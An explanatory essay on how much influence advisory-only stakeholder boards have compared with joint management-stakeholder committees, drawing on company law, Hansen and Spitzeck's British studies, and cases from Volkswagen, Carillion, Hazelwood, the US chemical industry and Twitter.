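# How much influence advisory-only stakeholder boards have over corporate decisions

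## Advisory boards, joint committees and what counts as influence

Many large companies keep a standing group of outsiders to advise them on matters such as pollution, working conditions or product safety. The members may be scientists, former politicians, trade unionists, customers or campaigners. The group is an advisory-only board if the company is free to reject its recommendations. Other companies have joint committees, where managers work on decisions together with outsiders or representatives of the company's own workers. Both are ways of hearing from stakeholders, the people and groups who can affect a company or are affected by its decisions.

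Some management researchers hold that joint committees change more of what companies do than advisory-only boards do, a claimed difference called the influence gap. Whether the gap exists matters to AI developers, among others, because some have set up external safety boards, in which outsiders advise on or decide about the safety of the developer's systems.

### One company, two designs

Volkswagen has tried both arrangements. In 2016, during the diesel emissions scandal, it appointed a Sustainability Council of nine outsiders, including a former EU climate commissioner and a former head of Germany's trade union confederation. The company picked the members, but they took instructions from no one and were to elect their own chair and write their own rules of procedure, according to the announcement in Automotive World, *Volkswagen Group appoints international Sustainability Council*.

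The council had better access than most such boards. Volkswagen's *Sustainability*, a chapter of the 2016 annual report, lists its rights to receive timely and comprehensive information, to be consulted and to raise topics of its own. Volkswagen also set aside €20 million for projects that the council proposed in its first two years, though members needed the company's agreement to carry them out. Members advised the Management Board and were also to meet the works council and individual departments, according to Volkswagen's *Inaugural meeting of Sustainability Council*. None of these rights let them stop a decision, and they did not control whether the council continued. Its second term ended in late 2022, and Volkswagen announced a successor with new people and a new strategy.

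The successor began work in 2024. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* describes four groups, each with three outside experts and three Volkswagen employees. In 2025 they worked on the company's performance indicators and on plans for particular topics, then discussed the results with the Board of Management. Volkswagen's *Alignment with sustainability strategy regenerate+* describes the two sides as working "on an equal footing", a phrase that refers to the discussion inside each group. The company still decides what to do with the results, and it could redesign these groups as it redesigned the council.

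The change follows the distinction in *Stakeholder Governance* (Hansen and Spitzeck, 2010) between traditional advisory boards and joint committees. A traditional advisory board consists only of stakeholders, sends its recommendations to management and does not see how management reaches its decisions. At best it can review progress in the next reporting period and comment on what is missing. A joint committee is a management committee in which stakeholders take part directly. They may hold one seat or most of the seats, and they may attend as guests or as members with full rights.

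### Who holds the power to decide

A company can reject its advisers' recommendations because company law puts directors in charge. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, a board of directors runs the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board may delegate much of its power to a committee, but only directors can sit on that committee, so a panel of outsiders can advise the board but not exercise its powers. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, which gives them a reason to seek advice but doesn't oblige them to follow it.

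British law is looser about delegation. Under the default rules for public companies in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, directors may delegate their powers to any person or committee they think fit, and may take those powers back. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain, however, that directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, except under an agreement the company has duly entered into or in a way its constitution authorises. *Oscars 2026*, the law firm RPC's guide to directors' duties, points out that directors can still take advice, provided they decide for themselves whether to follow it.

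A decision right is formal power to make, block or delay a decision. An outside body has a lasting decision right only if a charter, contract or statute grants it. Under German law, for example, employee representatives fill half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the board must approve decisions of fundamental importance.

A company can sign a contract that binds its board to someone else's approval. The founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company held contractual approval rights so broad that, in the words of a Delaware judge, they "rendered the Board an advisory body". The judge struck down several of them. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* recounts how the legislature then changed the law, from August 2024, to permit such agreements with stockholders. The state's supreme court later reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late,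 according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). The new provision covers current and prospective stockholders, so a panel of neighbours or scientists with no shares would probably need to get such rights through the charter instead.

### Membership, decision rights and publicity

People discussing advisory boards often confuse membership (whether managers sit on the body), decision rights (whether the body can stop anything) and publicity (whether the public sees its views). Any of these can exist without the others.

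Hansen and Spitzeck class the stakeholder board of Go-Ahead, a British transport company, as a joint committee. Five of its 14 members came from the company, alongside customers, employees and a pressure group, but the board was still advisory, and its job was to make suggestions about service quality, vehicle design and policy. At the Hazelwood power station, owned by International Power, outsiders held 11 of the 16 seats on a committee that shaped and monitored environmental policy. Even a majority like this binds a company only if the company has agreed to be bound. Unlike Go-Ahead's board, Meta's Oversight Board has no managers among its members, yet it can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts.

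Boards can also gain influence through publicity. Hansen and Spitzeck found cases in which stakeholders could put their own assessment in the company's published report. Managers can still ignore the assessment, but critics, customers and investors can read it. A duty to respond goes further by requiring the company to answer each recommendation, usually in public and by a deadline. The company may reject a recommendation, but it usually has to do so where others can judge its answer.

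Mixing up the three makes the influence gap hard to interpret. If joint committees do change more decisions, this might be because managers hear objections early, from people they have come to know, or it might equally be because some of these committees hold real powers. A company that wanted the same result would need to know which feature to copy.

The best-known scale of participation treats decision rights as the thing that counts. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways in which American city authorities involved poor residents in federal programmes. The ladder has eight rungs:

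| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's description |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation: officials "educate" or "cure" the participants |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism: residents hear and speak, but officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power: residents negotiate, hold most seats or run the programme |

On Arnstein's ladder of participation, an advisory-only board fits placation, where people may advise but the powerful keep the right to decide. It can also fall to the bottom rung, manipulation, for which Arnstein's standard example was the rubber-stamp advisory committee. Joint boards count as partnership only if the two sides share decisions under ground rules that neither can change alone. In Philadelphia, residents held only five of 11 seats on the policy committee, but they had influence because no plan could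 go to the city council until they had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. A joint committee that managers can overrule or abolish therefore belongs below partnership, however its seats are divided.

Arnstein meant the ladder to provoke, and conceded that in real life there might be 150 rungs that were less distinct from one another. Wenzel, Trittin-Ulbrich and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Toward Holistic Stakeholder Engagement*. They distinguish between giving input, shaping issues and procedures together, and holding decision-making rights, and they deny that these run from low to high. Input can shape a company's policy without any vote, and shared decision-making can be slow or stall. The ladder is a good guide to who holds power, but we need evidence to judge whether power is the only route to influence.

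### Counting influence

A board or committee's influence is the difference between what a company decides and what it would have decided without that body. Nobody can directly observe what the company would have decided. Companies can much more easily report an acceptance rate, the share of recommendations they say they accept, but that can include recommendations they would have acted on anyway.

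Suppose a board makes 20 recommendations and the company adopts 15, an acceptance rate of 75%. If managers had already planned 12 of those 15 before the board met, the advice changed three decisions. The board could only have changed decisions on the eight recommendations that managers had not already planned to carry out, so it changed three out of a possible eight, or 37.5%.

The answer depends heavily on the number of measures already planned. If that number is *k*, and all of them are among the 15 adopted, the board's share is (15 − *k*) / (20 − *k*):

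| Already planned | Open to change | Changed by the advice | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The same 75% acceptance rate is compatible with every row. At most 75% of the recommendations changed what the company did, and the share is that high only if the company had not already planned any of them. Board members can also raise the acceptance rate without changing any decisions, by recommending what they know management already wants.

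Counting recommendations can also understate a board's influence, because managers who expect the board to object may never put a proposal to it. If they drop four plans for that reason, the board in the example has changed seven decisions rather than three, but those four appear in no list of recommendations. A board whose recommendations are rarely accepted, or one that rarely sees a proposal worth opposing, could still have considerable influence.

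Correcting the first error requires dated evidence of what managers intended, such as budgets, draft plans or minutes. The second is harder to correct because an abandoned idea may leave no written record. Interviews with managers help, as do comparisons with similar companies that have no such board, though companies that invite outsiders in may have been more willing to change from the start. Most published accounts provide none of this evidence. Volkswagen, for instance, reports that its new groups gave input on performance indicators but does not say which indicators it would have chosen without them.

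Counting decisions also gives each one the same weight, although some matter more than others. Hansen and Spitzeck sort the issues that stakeholders work on into operational issues, such as a local environmental problem; managerial issues, such as a policy or the company's social responsibility strategy; and strategic issues, such as which products to sell. Operational problems often result from strategic decisions made elsewhere. A committee could get its way on every dust and noise issue at a plant and still have no say in whether the company builds another. A fair comparison between two bodies has to compare their influence at the same level of decision.

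### Representatives and experts

Whom the members speak for also matters. Some boards have members who represent an affected group, as the customers on Go-Ahead's board did. Volkswagen's council instead consists of experts. The company lists its outside members by specialism, such as biodiversity or climate legislation, and even those who work for campaign groups are there for their expertise.

Managers listen to experts and representatives for different reasons. An expert can tell them something they did not know, and has influence as long as they believe it. A representative can tell them what a group will tolerate, and has influence if that group can strike, sue or take its custom elsewhere. Representatives also risk co-optation, in which an organisation softens its critics by giving them a place inside it without real power. Arnstein reported that some mayors boasted in private of hiring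 militant Black leaders to muzzle them while destroying their credibility in their own community. She thought partnership worked best when residents' leaders answered to an organised base and had the money to hire and fire their own technicians and lawyers.

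## The case for joint committees, and the British study behind it

People who favour joint committees mostly start by arguing that these committees let outsiders speak earlier. Suppose a bus company plans to buy 40 vehicles. In January its engineers are comparing three models, and the company has signed nothing. If the committee comparing them includes a passenger who uses a wheelchair, that passenger can point out that one model's ramp is too steep, and the engineers can drop that model at no cost. An advisory-only board that first hears of the purchase in June, after the company has placed the order, can make the same point. But the company would then have to pay to alter the buses, so the board will probably get no more than a promise about the next order.

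Seeing the options early should also make the advice better, because committee members who know the budget and the rejected alternatives can propose things the company could do. If a manager objects to the price of a proposal, the manager and the members can look for a cheaper version in the same meeting. Hansen and Spitzeck stress that members of an advisory-only board do not see how management decides. Those members may therefore wait months to learn that managers had ruled out their main proposal before the board wrote it.

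Managers may also feel bound by advice they helped to write. A manager who has spent months drafting a waste policy with outsiders has defended it to colleagues and will meet those outsiders again next month, so dropping the policy means breaking a promise to people they know. A report from an outside board creates no such obligation, so managers can thank the board, publish the report and carry on as before.

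Joint committees also make follow-up easier, because many of them check the plans they helped to make. Hansen and Spitzeck give the example of a construction company that put one outside expert on each of five groups, covering water, biodiversity, carbon, community and sustainable construction. The groups developed the plans and monitored them. If the company falls behind on a target, the expert should hear about it at the next meeting rather than in the next annual report.

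Joint meetings can also give stakeholders direct access to senior managers. An energy company in the same collection held a forum every six months where its environmental director and senior directors from three business units met senior people from environmental organisations. They discussed the company's environmental policy and technologies such as cleaner ways of burning coal. A written recommendation might pass through several departments before reaching anyone that senior.

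None of this strictly requires managers and outsiders to share a committee. A company can show an advisory-only board its drafts in January, and Volkswagen's first council had a right to timely information. Reuters Events describes companies using advisory panels to identify problems and help develop strategies, and to comment on performance afterwards. *Critical Friends* (2007), by AccountAbility and Utopies, makes a similar case for panels. The two organisations had convened several and thought they helped companies move beyond defensiveness.

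Managers' commitment is the hardest part of a joint committee for an advisory-only board to copy, since no manager has helped write the board's recommendations. But writing a plan together also commits the outsiders. An environmentalist who has endorsed a plan will find it awkward to attack it in public, which is one way co-optation can happen. A seat on the committee also doesn't guarantee that outsiders see the real options, because managers still choose which proposals to bring and can settle the important ones beforehand.

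### What the researchers counted

Hansen and Spitzeck's research is the main attempt to find out whether joint committees work in practice. They started from "a gap between stakeholder engagement and governance" that AccountAbility and Utopies had described. Companies were consulting more and more people, but few researchers had looked at what companies did with the answers. Hansen and Spitzeck published three works on the subject in 2010 and 2011, the last with a third author.

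For a journal article in 2010, Hansen and Spitzeck compared the ways in which 46 companies had voluntarily given stakeholders a say. They worked from company reports, articles and websites. They sorted the engagements by how much power stakeholders had and by how much of the business they could discuss:

| | Specific issues | Wider strategy |
|---|---|---|
| More power | 12% | 14% |
| Less power | 61% | 13% |

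Stakeholders therefore had little power in 74% of the engagements, and in most of those they could discuss only specific issues. Similarly, Hansen and Spitzeck cite a study from the time of companies in Germany, only 11% of which could be said to empower stakeholders.

These figures describe what companies allowed stakeholders to do. In the researchers' scheme, people who help to identify issues have low power, and people who develop policies or make decisions have high power. The scheme is a reasonable way to classify roles, but it doesn't measure influence. A panel that persuaded a company not to open a mine might rank below one that helped to draft a policy the company would have adopted anyway.

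The researchers' September 2010 report drew on the Corporate Responsibility Index, a yearly benchmark run by Business in the Community, a British business-led non-profit. They chose 51 companies that had taken part every year, including Tesco, Unilever, Barclays and Rio Tinto. Each had filled in a questionnaire with tick-boxes and space for comments. Business in the Community checked the companies' self-ratings and changed them where necessary. The researchers classified the written comments for 2002 to 2008, consulting company reports and websites when they needed more detail.

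Advisory-only boards and joint committees together made up 8% of the instruments that companies used to engage stakeholders. Surveys and polls were far more common, at 23%, and another 29% were dialogues that the companies did not describe further. The researchers also recorded what each engagement had affected, according to the company:

| Impact stated by the company | Share of engagements |
|---|---|
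| Developing policies or programmes | 31% |
| No impact stated | 31% |
| Monitoring, review and measurement | 13% |
| Identifying issues, risks and opportunities | 8% |
| Gathering opinions | 6% |
| Developing performance indicators | 5% |
| Shaping the company's reporting | 4% |
| Changing products or services | 2% |

The 31% with no stated impact are hard to reconcile with the tick-box answers. By 2007 almost all of the companies rated themselves as having fully integrated stakeholders' views in every area the index covered, but when they had room to explain, they often wrote only that discussions had taken place.

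The 2% for products and services is suspiciously low, since customers were among the groups that companies engaged most often. Hansen and Spitzeck attribute this to companies consulting customers largely through surveys and market research, and being unable to trace a particular change back to them. If so, the table partly measures record-keeping. A committee's minutes and list of agreed actions document its influence in a way that a survey of 5,000 customers does not, even if the survey changed more.

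Spitzeck, Hansen and Grayson made the strongest claim in the last publication, *Joint management‐stakeholder committees* (2011). They concluded from the same 51 companies that joint committees strongly influence how companies monitor and measure performance and develop policy. They called the committees an effective tool for involving stakeholders in decisions, and therefore more likely to create trust. They also described their article as the first empirical investigation of how effective such committees are.

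### No measured difference between the two bodies

Evidence of an influence gap between joint committees and advisory-only boards requires matching figures for both. The study's stated findings do not include both.

In the September 2010 report, Hansen and Spitzeck count advisory-only boards and joint committees as one group when they give the 8% share. Companies reported that surveys, interviews, meetings and dialogue forums had considerably less impact than partnerships, advisory-only boards, joint committees and initiatives that bring many organisations together. The report therefore places advisory-only boards and joint committees in the same high-impact group, and it encourages companies to use both.

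The report does count the new advisory-only boards and new joint committees that companies set up each year separately. New advisory-only boards peaked in 2005, while the number of new joint committees was rising. These counts show what companies preferred, not what worked, and they are small, at no more than about a dozen a year. The 2008 data also cover fewer than half of the companies (the report gives both 21 and 23), because Business in the Community had stopped requiring yearly returns from those that had reached its top grade.

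The researchers later published a figure for joint committees alone. They found such committees at 14 of the 51 companies and reported that the dialogue had led to a change in the company in 75% of cases. By contrast, they said a specific effect was seldom visible for many other forms of dialogue, but they gave no percentage for advisory-only boards.

The changes credited to joint committees fell under monitoring, policy and performance indicators, reporting, and innovation. In the September 2010 table, these headings add up to 13 + 31 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 55% of all engagements. By this rough comparison, joint committees would be 20 percentage points ahead of the average. But that average includes the surveys and vague dialogues at the bottom of the scale. Advisory-only boards were in the stronger family, so their own figure was probably above 55% and their gap with joint committees probably smaller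 than 20 points. The gap could also be zero, or favour advisory-only boards.

The 20-point difference is also weak evidence because there were so few committees. Three quarters of 14 is not a whole number, so the researchers must have used some other base, but if it was close to 14, each case was worth about seven points. Three companies describing their committees a little more modestly would have eliminated the difference.

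What the 2011 conclusion counts as influence is also a problem. The researchers' own list says that many of the committees existed to shape and monitor policies. One food retailer's committee, for instance, was there to "shape and monitor policies". Finding that such committees affect policy and monitoring therefore shows little more than that they met and did their work. A company's description of its own committee can hardly show whether the outsiders made a difference.

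Spitzeck and colleagues acknowledged that they had relied on companies' answers and reports, and encouraged others to check the results against the opinions of stakeholders. Such a check could make a real difference, because Wenzel and colleagues distinguish between symbolic and substantive involvement, and the outsiders who attended the meetings are often best placed to tell the two apart.

The 51 companies may also have been readier to change than most, with or without a committee. All had volunteered for a responsibility benchmark year after year, and Hansen and Spitzeck regarded them as leaders that most companies would take time to follow.

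### Who sat on the committees

Hansen and Spitzeck list 15 joint committees, with a short description of each. The membership varies a good deal:

| Who took part alongside managers | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Outside stakeholders or experts | 8 |
| Employees or unions only | 4 |
| A representative of a co-operative's members | 1 |
| Guest speakers from outside, at two away days a year | 1 |
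| "Stakeholders", not further identified | 1 |

Only about half of the entries on the list clearly involve outsiders sitting with managers. Employees belong on such a list, though there is much better evidence about worker representation elsewhere. But one entry is a bank committee that negotiated employment conditions with the bank's unions. Union members can strike, while a lone environmentalist on a carbon committee has no comparable leverage, so the union committee's success would be weak evidence about the environmentalist's chances.

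Where outsiders did take part, they were usually a small minority. Most of the joint committees in the data were internal committees that had added a few stakeholders, and Hansen and Spitzeck's typical example is an environmental committee with one member from a campaign group. A media company's responsibility board had one outside adviser, and a bank's committee on community investment had two. So few outsiders can't outvote the company's own members, but they can object, ask for figures and embarrass people, which may be enough on some issues.

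Several of the committees did not decide much either. The energy company's forum gave feedback, and the bus company's board made suggestions. The 2011 article defines joint committees as bodies in which executives make decisions with stakeholders. By that definition, some of the listed bodies were advisory boards that included managers.

### What three of the committees could reach

Three of the committees belonged to companies whose later history is well documented. These cases show which decisions the outsiders had some access to, though none separates the committee's influence from other causes.

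Hansen and Spitzeck use Carillion, a British construction and support services company, as a model for how outsiders can help steer a company's whole approach to responsibility. The company's non-executive chairman led an early version of its Sustainability Committee, described in edie's *Case Study*. The other members were an executive director, senior managers and two independent advisers. The committee set targets, such as looking into a zero-waste strategy, and oversaw the yearly sustainability report. By the time of Hansen and Spitzeck's report, the chief executive chaired the committee. One outside adviser came from a government commission on sustainable development, and the other was a senior leader of a non-profit.

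With members of that rank, the committee could plausibly affect how Carillion built things. When the company led the construction of a headquarters for Britain's communications intelligence agency in Cheltenham, it planned deliveries to save around 200,000 lorry miles and recycled 48% of its waste by weight. Its sustainability plans covered every aspect of the project and went beyond what the client had asked for. It is impossible to tell from edie's account how much of this came from the two advisers and how much from managers who were already keen.

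Carillion kept meeting its environmental targets until shortly before it failed. In May 2017, edie reported that the company had cut its carbon footprint by 34% since 2011, slightly more than its target. Carillion's annual report, published that March, gave an outlook that a UK MP later described to its former directors as very optimistic. The company issued a profit warning in July and collapsed in January 2018. Murdo Murchison, an investor, told a parliamentary committee that the trouble could not all have arisen within a couple of months, and that there must have been earlier problems that investors had not seen.

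The Sustainability Committee can't fairly be blamed for this, because its job was to set environmental and social targets, which a committee can do well even while the company's finances collapse. But its outside members had sat with the chairman and later the chief executive, about as close to the top as a joint committee can get. This gave them no evident say in the financial decisions on which everything else depended, because sitting with powerful people gives access only to the subjects on the agenda.

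Outsiders held a majority on the environmental review committee at the Hazelwood coal-fired power station in Australia. The 11 outside members came from associations, government and non-profits. Citing a 2003 report by the station's owner, International Power, Hansen and Spitzeck credit the committee with a leading role in the plant's environmental policy, but they class its work as operational, the narrowest of their three levels.

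The parent company, International Power, handled its larger risks through a separate committee of its own people. *Corporate social responsibility*, a chapter of its 2003 annual report, describes a new health, safety and environment committee led by the head of operations and engineering, with representatives from each region. That committee met three times in the year and reported to the board. The chapter mentions Hazelwood's sponsorship of a road-safety school for children and the efficiency of its mine, but not the local committee on which the 11 outsiders had a majority.

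The review committee had not settled the biggest environmental question about Hazelwood, whether it should keep running, and that question went to a tribunal. Campaigners brought the case, *Australian Conservation Foundation v Minister for Planning*, and International Power sent a barrister. In 2004 the tribunal's president, Morris, had to decide whether a planning panel could refuse to consider the greenhouse gases that would result from the station's continued operation.

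Ten years later, on 9 February 2014, the neighbouring mine that supplied the station caught fire. The fire burned for 45 days and covered the town of Morwell in ash and smoke. Alcorn reported in the Guardian that the official inquiry had found the fire entirely foreseeable and criticised the operator's "minimal compliance" attitude to fire risk. The operator had no plan for a fire in the worked-out parts of the mine. The fire cost more than A$100 million.

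The fire is weak evidence about the committee. The only description of the committee dates from 2003. GDF Suez took over International Power in 2012, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Hazelwood power station*, so the committee may no longer have existed by the time of the fire. Even in 2003, it may have had no say over fire precautions in the mine.

The events before the fire are more instructive, because people outside the company had seen the danger. Environment Victoria (2014), a campaign group that took part in the inquiry, obtained government documents about covering and replanting old parts of the mine, which would have made it harder for fire to spread. A technical review board had warned the state regulator that the existing work was inadequate. According to the group, the regulator had not contacted the operator about its programme since 2009. Environment Victoria also reported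 evidence that the company had removed a corroded sprinkler system and not replaced it, because a 20-year-old policy did not require a replacement.

If that is right, the sprinkler policy predated the mine's sale to International Power in 1996. An outsider hoping to change the policy would have needed to know that it existed, that the pipes were gone and that the old coal faces could burn. The best argument for a joint committee is that it can bring such facts together, but only if its remit includes the mine and its members can ask for engineering records. A public inquiry, the Hazelwood Mine Fire Inquiry (2014), gathered these facts after the fire and made 18 recommendations. The Victorian Government's *Hazelwood Mine Fire Inquiry Vic Gov Implementation Plan* (2019) describes how residents' remaining concerns led ministers to reopen the inquiry in 2015. The reopened inquiry examined whether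 the fire had increased deaths and what should become of the valley's mines.

The stakeholder board at Go-Ahead, the bus company, had the widest brief of the three. Hansen and Spitzeck class it as strategic because it discussed services and vehicles, the things the company sells. In one place they describe the board as involved in decision-making about transport services, but elsewhere they give it only an advisory role. The advisory description is probably closer to the truth, since it comes with details of the board's membership and tasks.

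The board probably worked at a local level as well. Spitzeck and colleagues cite the 2008 annual report of a stakeholder board at the Oxford Bus Company, which is part of Go-Ahead. Passengers there could presumably give useful advice about ramps, cleanliness and late buses. The largest change to Oxford's services in those years came from an agreement between the Oxford Bus Company, its rival Stagecoach and the county council to redraw the city's network and run a joint timetable (TransportXtra, *Oxford’s bus operators agree to co-ordinate rather than compete*, 2010). The stakeholder board may have offered a view, but it was not a party to the agreement, and the company could not have made the change alone.

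One of the clearest cases of stakeholder power in Hansen and Spitzeck's report did not involve a committee. Co-operative Financial Services, a British banking and insurance group, asked its customers which ethical issues mattered to them, explored the answers in interviews and focus groups, and let customers approve or reject the resulting policy in a final vote. The policy determined which businesses the bank would take money from and where it would invest, and the company published statistics on the investments it had turned down.

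## The case that advisory-only boards change little

Members of an advisory-only board can't vote a policy down the way customers of Co-operative Financial Services could. Sceptics argue that the company's other powers over the board leave members with almost no leverage.

Suppose a manufacturer asks a board of outsiders to advise it on pollution. The company picks the members, so it can leave out the neighbour who is suing it. It also sets the agenda, so it can have the board discuss recycling while its directors plan a new plant. In 61% of the engagements that Hansen and Spitzeck compared, stakeholders had little power and could discuss only specific issues. Members learn about emissions mostly from what managers choose to show them. Managers can reject any recommendation, and the company can close the board if its members become a nuisance. Sceptics conclude that a company takes its board's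 advice only when doing so costs little.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a company could hold all these powers and still follow advice that is expensive to implement, if the advice was good enough or refusing it would be embarrassing. Suppose a filter would cost the manufacturer £2 million and save it £1.5 million in repairs and fines. Buying it would lose the company £500,000. But if board members would resign over a refusal, and the bad publicity would cost more than that, buying the filter would be cheaper. More generally, let *c* be the cost of following a recommendation, *b* the benefit the company expects from it and *r* the cost of refusing. A company that cares only about its own interests follows the recommendation when *c* < *b* + *r*.

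Board members can therefore change a decision by telling managers about a benefit they had missed, which raises *b*, or by making refusal more damaging to the company, which raises *r*. Sceptics need to show that the company's powers keep both effects small. They can plausibly argue that members who see only selected documents rarely find something managers missed, and that members chosen for being agreeable rarely resign.

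### Co-optation and decoupling

Much of this thinking goes back to *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the American sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, ran farm programmes and prided itself on working with local people. Selznick described two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role and shares the burdens of power with them, but not the power itself. Farmers' associations that helped to run the agency's fertiliser programme were in roughly this position. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives way to outsiders who are already powerful, often without admitting it. The agency depended on the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby, and it changed its policies to suit them, including the one on public ownership of land around its reservoirs.

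The colleges in Selznick's study matter as much as the farmers' associations that sceptics usually cite. They were able to change what the agency did because they had a power base of their own. If Selznick was right, an advisory-only board's influence depends heavily on what its members could do to the company without a seat on the board.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a different explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many committees and procedures because the people around them expect it. These structures can get in the way of daily work, so organisations often practise decoupling, which means keeping the structure while the work carries on as before. This doesn't require dishonesty, since a sustainability manager may sincerely believe in the advisory board while the engineers designing the next plant have never heard of it. Meyer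 and Rowan also expected such organisations to avoid inspecting results too closely, because doing so would expose the gap between the structure and the work.

A company that wants to soften its critics will probably choose a different board from one that only wants to look responsible. The first has to invite its critics, while the second does better with respected people who cause no trouble.

### Panels at American chemical plants

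The chemical industry has tried such boards on the largest scale. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that urged companies to sponsor community advisory panels. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes these panels as groups that discuss environmental issues and offer input to a plant's environmental management.

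Lynn and Chess (1994) reviewed the early evidence in *Community advisory panels within the chemical industry*, when more than 200 panels were operating. They found that the panels' goals, membership and impact varied, and warned that panels risked becoming tools for persuasion instead of changing health and safety. By 2000 there were more than 300 panels. In *Chemical industry's community advisory panels*, Lynn and colleagues (2000) surveyed community members of panels across the country and the company representatives who worked with them.

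The results broadly support the sceptics. Panels alerted companies to local concerns and built trust between members and the company, but were less effective at changing environmental performance. They also struggled to pass information back to the wider community. The survey measured participants' opinions rather than actual environmental performance, though, and "less effective" could mean anything from a modest effect to none. Even so, it is telling that the members who gave their time to the panels, and the companies that paid for them, did not rate their environmental results more highly.

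The survey also suggests that many panels may have changed little because few of their members were pushing for much change. Business organisations were well represented, while environmental groups, community organisations and health professionals were not. Yet members from these underrepresented groups were the most likely to see influencing the plant's health, safety and environmental performance as one of a panel's main jobs. This looks more like decoupling than co-optation, since a company can't use a panel to win over environmental groups that it hasn't invited.

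Most community members, but not most company representatives, thought that a panel worked better with access to independent technical experts. In the filter example, an independent engineer is the person most likely to discover that the filter would pay for itself.

### A panel that lost its access

The trade association's own national panel began meeting in 1989. It advised the association rather than a single company, but its members left an unusually detailed account of how advisers gain and lose influence. The panel had about 15 unpaid members at a time, including environmental campaigners and a trade union organiser, and met on 49 weekends.

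In its farewell message, the American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel (2001) said it had helped shape the industry's codes of practice and persuade the industry to accept an initial form of external evaluation. If true, this counts against the strict sceptical view, because letting outsiders check a company's management systems costs money and can reveal embarrassing faults. But the panel's members had an interest in claiming credit, and an industry that feared regulation after Bhopal might have accepted some outside checks anyway.

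The panel got less of what it wanted on subjects closer to the industry's political interests. It pressed the association year after year to bring its lobbying into line with Responsible Care, and at the end it still thought the two conflicted too often. It was also disappointed by the association's response to climate change. It said that in later years the association provided selected information and did not effectively use the panel's views on important changes.

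According to *My Seven Years as a Corporate Token* (Partridge, 2001), a former member's account of an association's advisory panel, the panel met four times a year until 1996, generally for three days. After that it met three times a year for two days, so its meeting time fell from about 12 days a year to six. Officials brought fewer proposals and more policies that were already settled. They also handed out reports at the meetings, though the reports were already weeks or months old, so members could not read them before the discussion. In 2000 the association adopted a new name and slogan and presented both to the panel as final decisions. Members mocked the slogan. That December the association told them by phone that the panel was over.

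Partridge suspected that the closure was linked to the presidential election, which the Supreme Court had settled days earlier in favour of a candidate friendlier to industry, but admits that this is speculation. The memoir also gives a more convincing explanation, which is that the executives who had started Responsible Care were retiring and their successors cared less about it. The panel had no right to see drafts, to meet a certain number of times or to continue existing, so its influence depended on the goodwill of particular people and ended when they left.

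Co-optation doesn't describe this panel well either. The association invited real critics, and they were still criticising it in their last message. They advised any future members to treasure their independence and to insist on early input and outside sources of information, and they asked the association to give people from outside the industry a part in choosing members. These requests cover nearly all the powers that sceptics say a company keeps for itself.

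### Closure by email

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to advise it on problems such as hate speech, child exploitation and suicide, and by 2022 about 100 independent organisations belonged to it. Fortune (2022) reported that Twitter disbanded the council by email on 12 December 2022, shortly before members were due to meet the company's representatives and less than two months after Elon Musk bought the company. In the email, Twitter thanked the volunteers and said that the council was "not the best structure" for bringing outside views into product and policy work, according to Axios' *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council* (2022).

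Members had little warning. According to a statement published by ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, senior staff had assured them that the company was committed to continuing the work. Even if the staff meant it, they couldn't bind the new owner.

The council's members also suffered for decisions they had not made. In their *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), former members explained that the council never ruled on specific posts or accounts. They accused Twitter's leadership of spreading disinformation about the members' role, and said that members who resigned had received huge amounts of abuse as a result. The farmers in Selznick's study also shared the burdens of power, but they received fertiliser in return.

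Twitter's case shows that a company can dissolve such a board without notice or a vote. It is much weaker evidence about the council's influence in the six years before, because a new owner might close a council that had achieved nothing or one that had achieved things the owner disliked. Advisory boards at Google and the police equipment company Axon also broke down in public, but they did so over particular objections, which better show what the advisers could do.

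### French mission committees

A French law of 2019 makes it possible to see what happens when a company gives up some of these powers but not all of them. It lets a company call itself mission-driven if it writes social or environmental objectives into its articles of association and sets up a mission committee to monitor them. The committee must be separate from the company's other governing bodies, as the translation by French Business Law sets out, and it reports every year to the shareholders' meeting. Its position differs from that of an ordinary board in several ways:

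| Company's power | Ordinary advisory-only board | French mission committee |
|---|---|---|
| Picking members | Company chooses | Company chooses, but must include an employee |
| Setting the agenda | Company chooses | Company writes the mission; the committee may make any check on it that it thinks fit |
| Controlling information | Company chooses | Committee must receive any document it needs for monitoring |
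| Rejecting advice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Closing the body | Allowed at any time | Company with 50 or more employees loses its mission-driven status |

An independent body must also check whether the company is meeting its objectives, normally at least every two years. If the company isn't meeting them, or if the committee can't get the documents it needs, any interested person can ask a court to make the company stop calling itself mission-driven, according to *Quality of “mission business”* (2025) in the French government's Service Public business guide.

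These committees are not made up purely of outsiders. KPMG (2023) found that 96% had at least one member from outside the company, but outsiders were in the majority on only 68%. The trade union confederation CFDT pointed out in *L'entreprise à mission, un projet collectif* (2021) that the law requires only one employee member.

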